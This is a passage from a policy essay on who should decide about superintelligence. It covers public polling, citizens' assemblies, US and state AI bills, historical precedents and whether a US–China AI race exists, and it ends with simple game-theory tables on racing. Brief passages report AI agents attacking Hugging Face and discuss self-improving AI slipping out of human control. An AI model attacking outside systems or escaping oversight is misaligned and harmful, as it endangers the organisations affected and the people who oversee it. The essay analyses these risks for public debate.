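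AP-NORC also asked what the government should treat as important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Defenders of the race therefore can't easily claim to speak for the public. But respondents could call every goal important, so they didn't have to choose between a slower pace and a Chinese lead.

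Poll answers can change a great deal when the question mentions a cost. In a Politico poll that RealClearPolling describes in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent of respondents supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. Support for slowing AI might also fall if the question mentioned China.

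Many respondents also have limited knowledge of AI. In March, 53 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about it. A poll can record such opinions accurately, but it involves no discussion, and no official has to act on the result. Anyone who wouldn't accept a favourable poll as enough to permit superintelligence shouldn't treat an unfavourable one as settling the matter.

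### Five ways to decide

Public deliberation can take several forms. In a *citizens' assembly*, people chosen by lot hear from experts, talk for several days and write recommendations. A *deliberative poll* uses a larger random sample. The organisers survey the participants, give them balanced briefing papers and time to discuss in small groups, and survey them again to see how their views changed.

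| Form | Who takes part | Whom it binds | How long it takes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | elected representatives | everyone in the country or state | weeks to many years | lobbying, deadlock, late starting dates |
| Agency rules | officials, and anyone who sends comments | companies, within powers the legislature has granted | weeks to several years | industry influence, lawsuits, a change of government |
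| Citizens' assembly | roughly 40 to 150 people chosen by lot | nobody, unless a government has promised to act | four days to nine months | the government ignores it |
| Deliberative poll | hundreds of people chosen by lot | nobody | an afternoon or a weekend, after months of preparation | organisers choose the questions |
| Referendum | all voters | the government, where the constitution allows it | a year or more | money, misleading claims, a choice of only yes or no |

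Binding methods of public decision involve the least discussion among ordinary citizens, so countries sometimes combine them with methods that allow more. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge began hearing evidence on abortion in November 2016 and recommended a change in April 2017. A parliamentary committee then considered the proposal, two-thirds of voters approved it in a referendum in May 2018, and a new law followed that December. The process took about two years. The United States could not copy it exactly, because its constitution does not provide for a national referendum.

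An assembly without such a path to a vote depends on goodwill. At France's climate convention of 2019–20, 150 people met for seven weekends and wrote 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of governing by lot, reports that more than 60 percent of the proposals became policy. But the members gave the government's handling of them an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

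Agency rules are less visible and vary most in speed. An American agency normally has to publish a draft, collect and answer comments, and then often defend the rule in court. The 16 federal rules that the US Government Accountability Office examined in 2009 had taken about four years on average. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs was far quicker with a fraud law that came into force on 31 July 2024. On 16 September, it published its criteria for which advertising platforms the law covers, according to its *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms* (2024).

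### What citizens have concluded about AI

That fraud law is also the best evidence for the claim that deliberation can keep up with AI. In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, inviting people to discuss false information and AI. According to the ministry's *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, it received 1,760 usable replies, and 447 people met online in 44 small groups on the afternoon of 23 March. One question they discussed was whether large platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more strictly. Tang, the digital minister at the time, recalls that the resulting package left more than 85 percent of people happy and that "by July, all the law had passed". *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*, by Tseng and Yang, confirms that parliament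 passed the fraud law on 12 July, which was only 111 days after the meeting.

The meeting was only one of the causes. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Justice, the cabinet had been running an anti-fraud strategy since July 2022, and it approved the draft law in May 2024. The citizens joined a process that was already well under way. They were also working on a narrow problem that almost everybody wanted to solve, which is much easier than deciding whether to build superintelligence.

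Participants in a Swiss citizens' assembly on AI chose their own topics. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire, 177 volunteered for the four-day assembly, and 40 took part over two weekends in November 2025. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right, which the organisers partly corrected when they drew the final 40. The participants wrote 20 non-binding proposals, including a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

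The 40 participants wrote that AI may be developing too fast "for the pace of politics", yet none of their proposals would slow it down, and two were for more AI research or funding. Switzerland has no frontier AI company to restrain, so their proposals may be a poor guide to what an American assembly would want. The participants also came to view AI more favourably. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a controlled experiment in which people who learned about specific uses of AI in official decisions also became more supportive of them. People who care about consent should still want deliberation, even though it may not produce the slowdown some critics expect.

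Companies have sponsored deliberation too. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* covers a forum held for Meta, in which 1,545 people in four countries discussed chatbots. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that the views of chatbot users and non-users had generally moved closer together by the end. In November 2025 the lab gathered 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, with Meta, Microsoft and four other firms as partners. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but became more open to it if a user had to approve each action. It does not name OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as partners, and the firms that took part can ignore the advice.

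All these exercises dealt with how people should use AI or how governments should regulate its use. Nobody has yet put the question in the October 2025 statement to a randomly chosen group with time to study it. Doing so could take less than a year and would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

### Asilomar and Warnock

Scientists and governments have faced similar choices in biology. In July 1974, a group of American researchers led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might spread disease. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met for a few days at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and to defer the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines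 in June 1976. The process took just under two years, and researchers observed the halt without a law to enforce it.

It was quick partly because the public was not involved. The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety and set aside biological weapons and the altering of human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. When Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier experiments, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended such work in the summer of 1976 and appointed a panel of residents who were not specialists. After months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards, and the council wrote this into law in February 1977, about seven months after the suspension began.

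Britain chose a slower route for embryo research. In 1982, four years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, the government appointed a 16-member committee of doctors, lawyers, a theologian and others, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee took evidence from hundreds of organisations and members of the public. In 1984 it recommended a licensing body and a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, which is about when the first trace of the body's axis appears and an embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members opposed all embryo research. Parliament enacted the limit in 1990, eight years after the inquiry began. In the meantime, a voluntary licensing body supervised the work.

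Britain could take eight years because nobody in 1984 could keep an embryo alive in a dish for anything near 14 days. Researchers first came close in 2016. The limit banned something no one could yet do, so few people had anything to lose. A ban on superintelligence would have the same advantage, but with much less time to spare. Telling whether an AI system outperforms people at nearly all mental work is also far harder than counting days.

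### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is expensive.

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gives uncertainty about the risks as a reason for his company's past caution on regulation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. By June 2026 he considered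 the dangers clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft, with compulsory outside tests and a government power to block unsafe models. But by then, he thought, the first official steps were already at least a year behind the technology.

Lawmakers can ease the dilemma. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to reverse, and a legislature can give a regulator emergency powers now and leave the details for later. The dilemma is also less of a problem for a simple limit than for a detailed code. Warnock's committee could set a 14-day limit without predicting what embryo research would discover. A simple limit can still be a serious mistake if the danger behind it turns out to be imaginary.

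### The calendar of laws and the calendar of models

American lawmaking on frontier AI can be set beside what the companies were doing at the time.

| Date | Lawmakers | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| February 2024 | A California senator introduces SB 1047, a safety bill | |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes it | OpenAI releases o1, a model trained to reason at length |
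| August 2025 | | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, a narrower transparency law | |
| December 2025 | New York enacts its own law, the RAISE Act | |
| Spring 2026 | | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows that models pose serious risks to computer security |
| July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| December 2026 | Three major federal bills are pending | |

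California took 19 months to get from its first bill to a signed law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Even after a law is signed, it may be delayed or replaced. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on the use of AI in important decisions such as hiring, then postponed it from February to June 2026, according to Government Technology. Critics had called the law unworkable, and before June, The Gazette reported that a working group had agreed on a replacement with the governor's support. In October 2025, between the postponement and that agreement, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed the law's proposals in a deliberative poll, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab describes in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

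Congress has been slower than the states. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had left committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan proposal for audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares its revised version with two newer bills. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would go further and let officials limit how fast a company's models grow more capable. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

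The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin 18 months after it passed. If Congress had passed it in June 2025, before GPT-5 existed, those measures would only be starting now.

Legislatures sometimes move faster. In March 2020 Congress passed a relief law worth about two trillion dollars within 16 days of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic. That speed leaves little time for deliberation, but some deliberation can happen beforehand. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) suggests that an assembly decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency and review afterwards whether they stayed within those limits. Experts would still diagnose the problem, and officials would choose the response.

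### Knowledge and money

A common objection is that the public doesn't understand AI. DemocracyNext answers in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* that experts can tell us what is possible but the public should decide what is desirable. This is right about values, since people can judge whether faster cures are worth a 5 percent chance of extinction without knowing how to train a model. But the judgement changes if the chance is 0.1 percent, and experts disagree about the chance. Participants have to rely on the experts they hear, so whoever picks those experts has a great deal of influence. The main expert at the Swiss assembly came from the centre that organised it, although participants rated its neutrality highly. A good assembly on superintelligence would have to hear from Andreessen's side as well as Häggström's.

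Money can distort any process that ends in a vote. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about 200 million dollars to win a California referendum on the status of their drivers. In his June essay, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing and jobs. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably a step back from existing law. Critics of AI spend money too. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute started a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation.

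The better-funded side can lose, as it did in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* credits the defeat to a coalition in which many groups cared mainly about child safety, and doubts that the moratorium would have failed if it had covered only laws on extreme risks. People chosen by lot are harder to influence with money than legislators, since they have no campaigns to pay for and nobody knows in advance who they will be. But they have no power, so a company can wait and lobby whoever receives their report.

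### Company heads as a substitute

If public decisions take years, company heads might slow down on their own in the meantime, as some elected officials have asked them to. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* on behalf of the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws. They called on the companies to agree on a common pace, with outside checks, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act. They added that this agreement would not replace legislation.

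The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to leaving the matter with the industry at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he grants that Amodei is sincere but observes that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei could revise any part that got in the way. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and compares them to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He adds that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers around them will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs.

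Karpf is unfair to write that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since the June essay asks for the government to have the power to block models. Even so, the leaked bill supports Karpf's suspicion that the company's interests would shape the details. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups also told the Senate that the government, not the companies, must set binding standards. None of this is a reason for a company to keep racing until a law passes. A company can slow down voluntarily to give the public more time to decide, though this is not a substitute for public consent.

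### Whose public?

Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a perfect American decision would leave out nearly everyone exposed to the risk. Fortune (2023) published a proposal for a global assembly to agree on the limits of AI and local assemblies to turn those limits into policy. The European Union had already shown that people from many countries can deliberate together when it held four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens each in 2021 and 2022. A global assembly could find out what people want, but no world government exists to carry out its advice, and citizens of authoritarian states might not be free to speak.

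If exposing people to a grave risk requires their consent, Americans can't give it on behalf of Indians or Nigerians, so a vote in Congress to go ahead would not be enough. A vote to hold back would not need consent from people abroad, because it would put none of them in new danger from American laboratories. But it would not bind laboratories in China, and how much that matters depends on what they are trying to build.

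## Whether there is a race, and what winning it would bring

The American officials who rejected a slowdown in September 2026 assumed that China is trying to win. The day after Amodei published his essay, Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC11, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Johnson told Reuters and other reporters that losing the edge to China would have "serious national security implications for every American family". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further a few days earlier, saying that if China wins, "there is no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth comes closest to stating premise 6 outright, with his view that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race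 Isn’t Real*, 2026).

None of these remarks explains what winning would mean. Prasad and Welch are more careful in *AI Race*, written when GPT-4 was still the standard of comparison. They distinguish a *definite* race, which has a finish line and a permanent winner, from an *indefinite* one, in which the runners can keep overtaking each other and what matters is who is ahead at any moment. They think AI is an indefinite race and that the United States must stay in front anyway. One reason is that advanced AI could make an economy grow much faster, and large economies tend to win long wars, as the Allies did by outproducing Germany and Japan. The other is that Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan if they saw that they had briefly drawn level with America and expected to fall behind again.

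This version is much harder to refute than Bessent's because it depends on neither superintelligence nor a final victory. But the argument about Taiwan also applies to Chinese leaders, who would feel the same pressure to act at once if they expected America to pull away for good, and an American sprint could create that expectation. Prasad and Welch also make an exception if fears about safety become "overwhelming", and many critics believe they already have.

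Whether the officials are right depends on what China is trying to build, how far behind it is, how long a lead would last, and what the leading country could do with it.

### What China is trying to build

Since publishing a national plan in 2017, China's government has aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its published policy hardly mentions the separate goal of building superintelligence first. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, refers to neither AGI nor superintelligence. It promotes the use of AI in factories, offices and services, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic change. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that commits it to very little. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power,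 which a state drive towards AGI would probably require.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that their companies are pursuing AGI, though they have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its share sale, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt the American method of training ever larger language models, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. But at least one Chinese company is evidently following the American method as far as its chips allow. In July 2026 the start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). That is almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4 has, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*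 (scaling01, 2026).

The lack of a Chinese state plan is weaker evidence against a race than critics of the race argument sometimes suggest. American companies started trying to build superintelligence without a state project, and Chinese companies could do the same. A secret military programme would not appear in a Five-Year Plan. And a government that now sees AI as something like electricity could change its mind.

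Premise 5 is therefore true of advanced AI in general, because Chinese companies are building it and would continue if American companies slowed down. For superintelligence, the public evidence shows ambition in some Chinese companies and cautious interest from the Chinese government, which is far less than an all-out national effort to build it.

### How far behind China is

Several organisations, including the research institute Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), have measured the gap by giving the same tests to models from both countries. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a related comparison. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight* model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers.

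| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average (from 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| AISI | open and closed models, cyber tasks, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed ones, cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
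| Epoch AI | open and closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The last three rows only approximate the gap between the countries, since they compare open models with closed ones. All five rows still suggest a lag of months.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference in performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Caixin Global (2026) reported this as near parity. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) used the figure to explain American anxiety. But a difference in scores doesn't show how many months or years separate the models. If both answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores will be close no matter how much longer the weaker model took to reach that level.

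The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the choice of test. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on and found that V4 Pro matched American models that were about eight months old. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

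CAISI also puts all models on one scale, where every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro has 800. The difference of 460 multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time, which is a large gap for eight months. CAISI is part of a government that has a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

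Kimi K3 narrowed the gap again. A day after its announcement, it ranked third on testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to scaling01. It still trailed the American trend in computer security, The Decoder reported, though CAISI warns that its estimate for K3 rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks. These measurements run only to the summer of 2026 and cover only released models, so outsiders can't compare what companies in either country are keeping back.

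The gap in computing power is wider. American export controls have cut Chinese firms off from the best chips, and DW reports that many have turned to cheaper open models that are "good enough". Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train its Qwen3-Max model in 2025, and that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 33 times as many, for Grok 4. Epoch calls these estimates speculative. Yet the two models score almost the same on its index of general ability, at 145 and 147. Either Alibaba is much more efficient, or a company that is catching up needs far less computing power than the leader.

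By the simplest calculation, this evidence supports the race argument. If China is eight months behind and only American companies stopped for a year, Chinese companies would be four months ahead at the end of it.

### Whether a lead would last

That arithmetic assumes Chinese companies would keep their pace with nobody ahead of them. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that a leader in AI speeds up its followers. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 and kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew that training a model to reason at length could work. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

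Companies also learn from each other's products by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Bessent himself told Congress that Chinese firms distil closed American models (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). His complaint fits badly with "no day after tomorrow", because if a follower can learn so much from the leader, America could recover from second place too.

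Copying also means that American companies would lose less of their lead by pausing. Suppose again that China is eight months behind and American companies stop for a year, but that half of China's progress comes from following American work. Chinese companies would then make six months' progress during the pause and still be two months behind. Nobody knows the real share, and it will fall as Chinese researchers make more discoveries of their own.

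Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, which both depend on knowledge found in factories and among experienced engineers. America and its allies may therefore keep their lead in chips much longer than their lead in models.

Leads in models could also become more durable. Rivals can distill a company's best model only while the company lets outsiders use it. A company that kept its best system in-house, and used it to build the next one, would prevent this. Spies might still steal the model, and Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI companies could keep out a capable state. Even so, a lead would probably last longest in a fast, secretive race, the kind that defenders of speed fear most.

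### From a lead to dominance

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that nobody really won a race for electricity, cars or computers. Some inventors and their companies became very rich, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander thinks AI would resemble them only if a system improved itself from roughly human to godlike ability almost overnight. Nobody would then have time to test or correct it, and the winner would very likely lose control. This weakens the case for racing, because coming second is tolerable unless AI improves that suddenly, in which case coming first may be fatal.

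An outcome between these two is also possible. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that America's lead in cars lasted from about 1900 to the 1960s, a period that included both world wars. Others answered that Germany was short of trucks in the Second World War because it lacked oil and industry, regardless of who had invented the car. Alexander also doesn't fully support his claim that very fast progress would escape control. Someone could expect very fast progress and still consistently expect control to hold.

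A lead of a few months would bring a decisive strategic advantage only if several claims are all true.

- AI progress speeds up so much that a short lead becomes a huge gap in ability.
- The follower can't close the gap by copying or stealing.
- The leader can turn its AI into weapons, industrial output or political influence before the follower catches up.
- That power overcomes the follower's nuclear weapons.
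- The leader's government chooses to dominate others with it.

Suppose self-improvement makes research ten times faster. A leader that starts seven months before its rival gains 70 months of progress at the old pace, or nearly six years. But it has only those seven months to build and use whatever it needs before the rival begins the same process. Factories and missile tests don't run ten times faster just because research does. Arbel and Tokson also expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow self-improvement, and China is strong in electricity. They wrote in May 2026, and their doubts have been harder to defend since Amodei reported that self-improvement is beginning across the industry, though we don't know how far it will go.

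Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's systems are not connected to any network that an AI could attack. China would face a similar difficulty with American missile submarines, which stay hidden at sea for months. A state that thought it was about to lose its deterrent might also strike first, so even an attempt at dominance could start a war.

Rough numbers show how much depends on these claims. Suppose each has a 70 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. Suppose too that domination by the rival would be as bad as a catastrophe, a loss of 100, and that an ordinary lead would cost us only 5. Our expected loss from the rival's lead is then

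0.17 × 100 + 0.83 × 5 ≈ 21.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, racing was the better reply only when this loss exceeded about 22, so holding back is now slightly better. If each claim instead has an 80 percent chance, the expected loss rises to 36 and racing is clearly better. Nobody can measure these chances well enough to choose between 70 and 80 percent. Premise 6 could be true, but officials state it with a confidence that the evidence doesn't support.

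Alexander also questions whether a safe Chinese victory would be so terrible. He suggests that a ruler with limitless wealth and no possible rebels would have no reason to put anyone in a camp. That may be true, but it relies heavily on one ruler's good nature.

### How the race story took hold

Transformer traces the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its AI plan. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, appeared before the Senate to answer for the misuse of users' data and said that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, senior members of the Biden administration took up the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage.

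The Trump administration still treats AI as a race, but it has changed the goal from AGI to market share. Several of its advisers have rejected the idea that AGI is near, and Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. The two goals have led to opposite policies, since America should keep its best chips from China if it is racing to AGI, but sell them if it is competing for market share.

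Many of those who spread the story of an AI race gained from it. The military contractor Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and soon afterwards started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's AI safety bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could match it. One official later concluded that the warning was only a sales pitch.

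An argument can be self-serving and still be true. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race sincerely believe in it, and the measurements showing Chinese models a few months behind don't come from anyone selling AI. Critics of the race have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, and Garekar reports that Sacks has accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. A speaker's interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, which exists for how close Chinese models are but is mostly missing for a Chinese sprint to superintelligence.

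Talk of a race may also help to create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They warned that even if nobody is racing yet, such talk can make governments more suspicious, discourage cooperation on safety, and persuade a rival to start. Arbel and Tokson call this a *security dilemma*, in which each side's defensive steps look like threats to the other. America invests because it fears China, Chinese officials see the investment as a threat and spend more, and Americans then cite that spending as proof that their fear was justified.

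The evidence that this has happened with AI is thin. In the summer of 2025, Washington published its AI Action Plan, whose first sentence describes a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai at the time said the plan made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China, but that is one person's remark. China's own plan came before most of the American talk, so that talk can't have started the rivalry, though it may be worsening it.

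### Two false alarms

The United States has twice badly misjudged a race with a military rival. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would get an atomic bomb, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists, access to uranium and, from 1939, an army research programme. But in June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, gave the armaments minister, Albert Speer, no hope of a bomb in time for the war, and Germany continued only modest reactor research. That month Roosevelt approved a full American effort to build a bomb, which cost about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

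In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team searched the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave and was gone by Christmas. Hardly anyone followed him. The Americans tested their bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Rotblat later recalled hearing the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

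The second false alarm began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By then American satellites had begun to photograph Soviet territory, and in September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviets actually had four. The United States still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

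In both cases, Americans had few ways to observe the rival directly, so they inferred what it was doing from what it could do and, in part, from its boasts. During the missile scare, the highest estimates came from the Air Force, which would operate the American missiles. Both programmes continued after the fear that had justified them was gone. This last sign is perhaps the most useful, because anyone can check for it in advance by asking supporters of a race what discovery about the rival would make them stop.

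### When the rival really was racing

Some rivals do race. Prasad and Welch cite Germany, which passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its navy and challenge Britain's. Britain could see the buildup because the laws were public and anyone could watch the ships being launched. When Britain launched the much more powerful HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany began building ships of the same type. Britain responded to the scare of 1909 by ordering eight more. In 1914 it still had about three dreadnought battleships for every two German ones, but staying ahead didn't prevent the war. The editor of Prasad and Welch's essay adds that both navies were partly building the wrong vessels, because they had neglected submarines.

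The United States made the opposite mistake with the Soviet atomic bomb and underestimated its rival. Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had already copied important American designs. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. For four years only the United States had atomic bombs, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. This is the closest history comes to a test of decisive strategic advantage, and the American monopoly did not provide one. The test is not conclusive, because the Americans could have tried to use their monopoly more ruthlessly, as some people urged at the time.

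Anyone can download and measure the leading Chinese open models, so evidence about Chinese AI is in one respect much better than evidence about Soviet missiles was in 1958. But nobody can tell from the models whether China's government intends to reach superintelligence first. Signs of that would include a large state budget for the purpose, chips concentrated at a few guarded sites, and silence from companies that used to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. In the summer of 2026, Chinese companies were still giving away some of their strongest models.

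## When racing is the best reply to a rival: the simplest games

Even if a rival is certain to race, racing may not be our best reply. Katja Grace wrote in TIME in May 2023 that someone can always get ahead and win a classic arms race, but with AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing could be the losing move. She compares humanity to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that he himself could sprint more carefully than Bob.

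Grace lists what the choice of whether to race depends on, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how much the danger grows when another party speeds up, and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. She puts no numbers on these, so her essay shows only that AI may differ from an arms race, while a small game can show when it does.

### The rules

We and a rival each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. For us, winning safely is worth *W*, the rival winning safely is worth *L*, both holding back is worth *C*, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The rival's payoffs mirror ours. The probability of a catastrophe is *q* if one side races and *p* if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer wins, and two racers are equally likely to win.

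| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | *C* | (1 − *q*)*L* |
| We race | (1 − *q*)*W* | (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 |

Different numbers turn this into four different games. All the figures below are invented illustrations, with *W* always 100.

| Game | *L* | *C* | *q* | *p* | Both hold back | We race alone | We hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
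| Prisoner's dilemma | 20 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 60 | 90 | 18 | 48 |
| Stag hunt | 20 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 24 |
| Chicken | 60 | 70 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 70 | 80 | 48 | 24 |
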